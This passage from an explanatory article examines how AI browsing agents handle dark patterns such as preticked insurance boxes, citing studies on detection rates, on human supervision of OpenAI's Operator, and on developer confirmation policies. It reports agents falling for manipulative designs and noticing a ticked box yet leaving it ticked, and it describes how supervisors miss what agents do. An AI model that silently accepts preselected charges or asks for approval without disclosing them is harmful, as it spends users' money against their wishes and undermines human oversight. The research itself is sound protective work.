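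With the best instructions, the agent found every case where a prominent element distracted from the user's goal and 91% of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps. It found only 41% of the cases of hidden information, which often require opening menus or comparing pages to detect. A ticked box is visible on one page, so it should be among the easier designs to recognise.

Sun and colleagues could not test that, because harmful defaults were too rare on these sites to include. Their agent also never submitted a request, so it had no reason to undo anything. The study shows only that GPT-5 can recognise many manipulative designs when asked to look for them. In DECEPTICON, the same model fell for 39.4% of dark patterns even when warned about the right category. The sites and designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with traces in which agents noticed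 a ticked box and left it ticked.

### People watching an agent

A person watching the agent could catch what it misses. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 80.0% of people who supervised an agent (probably 8 of 10) avoided the preticked data-sharing box, compared with 33.3% of people who worked alone. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

Supervision may not explain this result, because participants watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, which had stopped at this point to ask for confirmation. The request clearly signalled that a decision was due, even to someone who would have skimmed past the box when working alone. Participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it asked them to confirm.

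Avoiding the box also meant something different for supervisors, who could not untick it themselves. They could only let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task, which counted as disagreement. Tang and colleagues found that participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided dark patterns without identifying them. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished, as when a traveller avoids the insurance by cancelling the whole booking.

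A pause did not always help. Operator paused on five of the 16 sites. Supervisors did better than people working alone on four of them, but on the fifth, which pushed people to register unnecessarily, only 25% of supervisors avoided the dark pattern, compared with 40% of people working alone. On the other eleven sites, Operator had already avoided the dark pattern in the recording, so supervisors had little to correct.

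Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess the agent's reasons, because the screen showed only its actions.

Two extra groups would separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the pause. One would work alone but see a confirmation question before subscribing, and the other would watch an agent that never paused.

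### What developers tell agents to ask about

OpenAI's 2025 policy for Operator, which explains those pauses, also covered orders and payments, according to Tang and colleagues. In the documentation for its computer use tool, Anthropic similarly advises developers to have a person confirm anything that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, paying or agreeing to terms of service.

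Both policies cover an agent's actions, but an agent accepts a preticked box by doing nothing. On the airline's page, the first step that clearly requires confirmation is the payment. If the agent asks, "Shall I pay £94 for your flight to Lisbon?", the traveller may well say yes. She is much more likely to catch the mistake if it asks, "Shall I pay £80 for the flight and £14 for insurance that the airline preselected?"

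Tang and colleagues recommend confirmations that show what the agent inspected, which alternatives it considered and which preticked boxes it found. An agent has to notice a box to list it, but it doesn't have to decide whether the user wants what the box selects, such as insurance.

More confirmations could also make each one less effective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it, although changing its appearance can slow the decline. This can happen to the person who approves an agent's purchases, though not to an agent without memory of earlier tasks.
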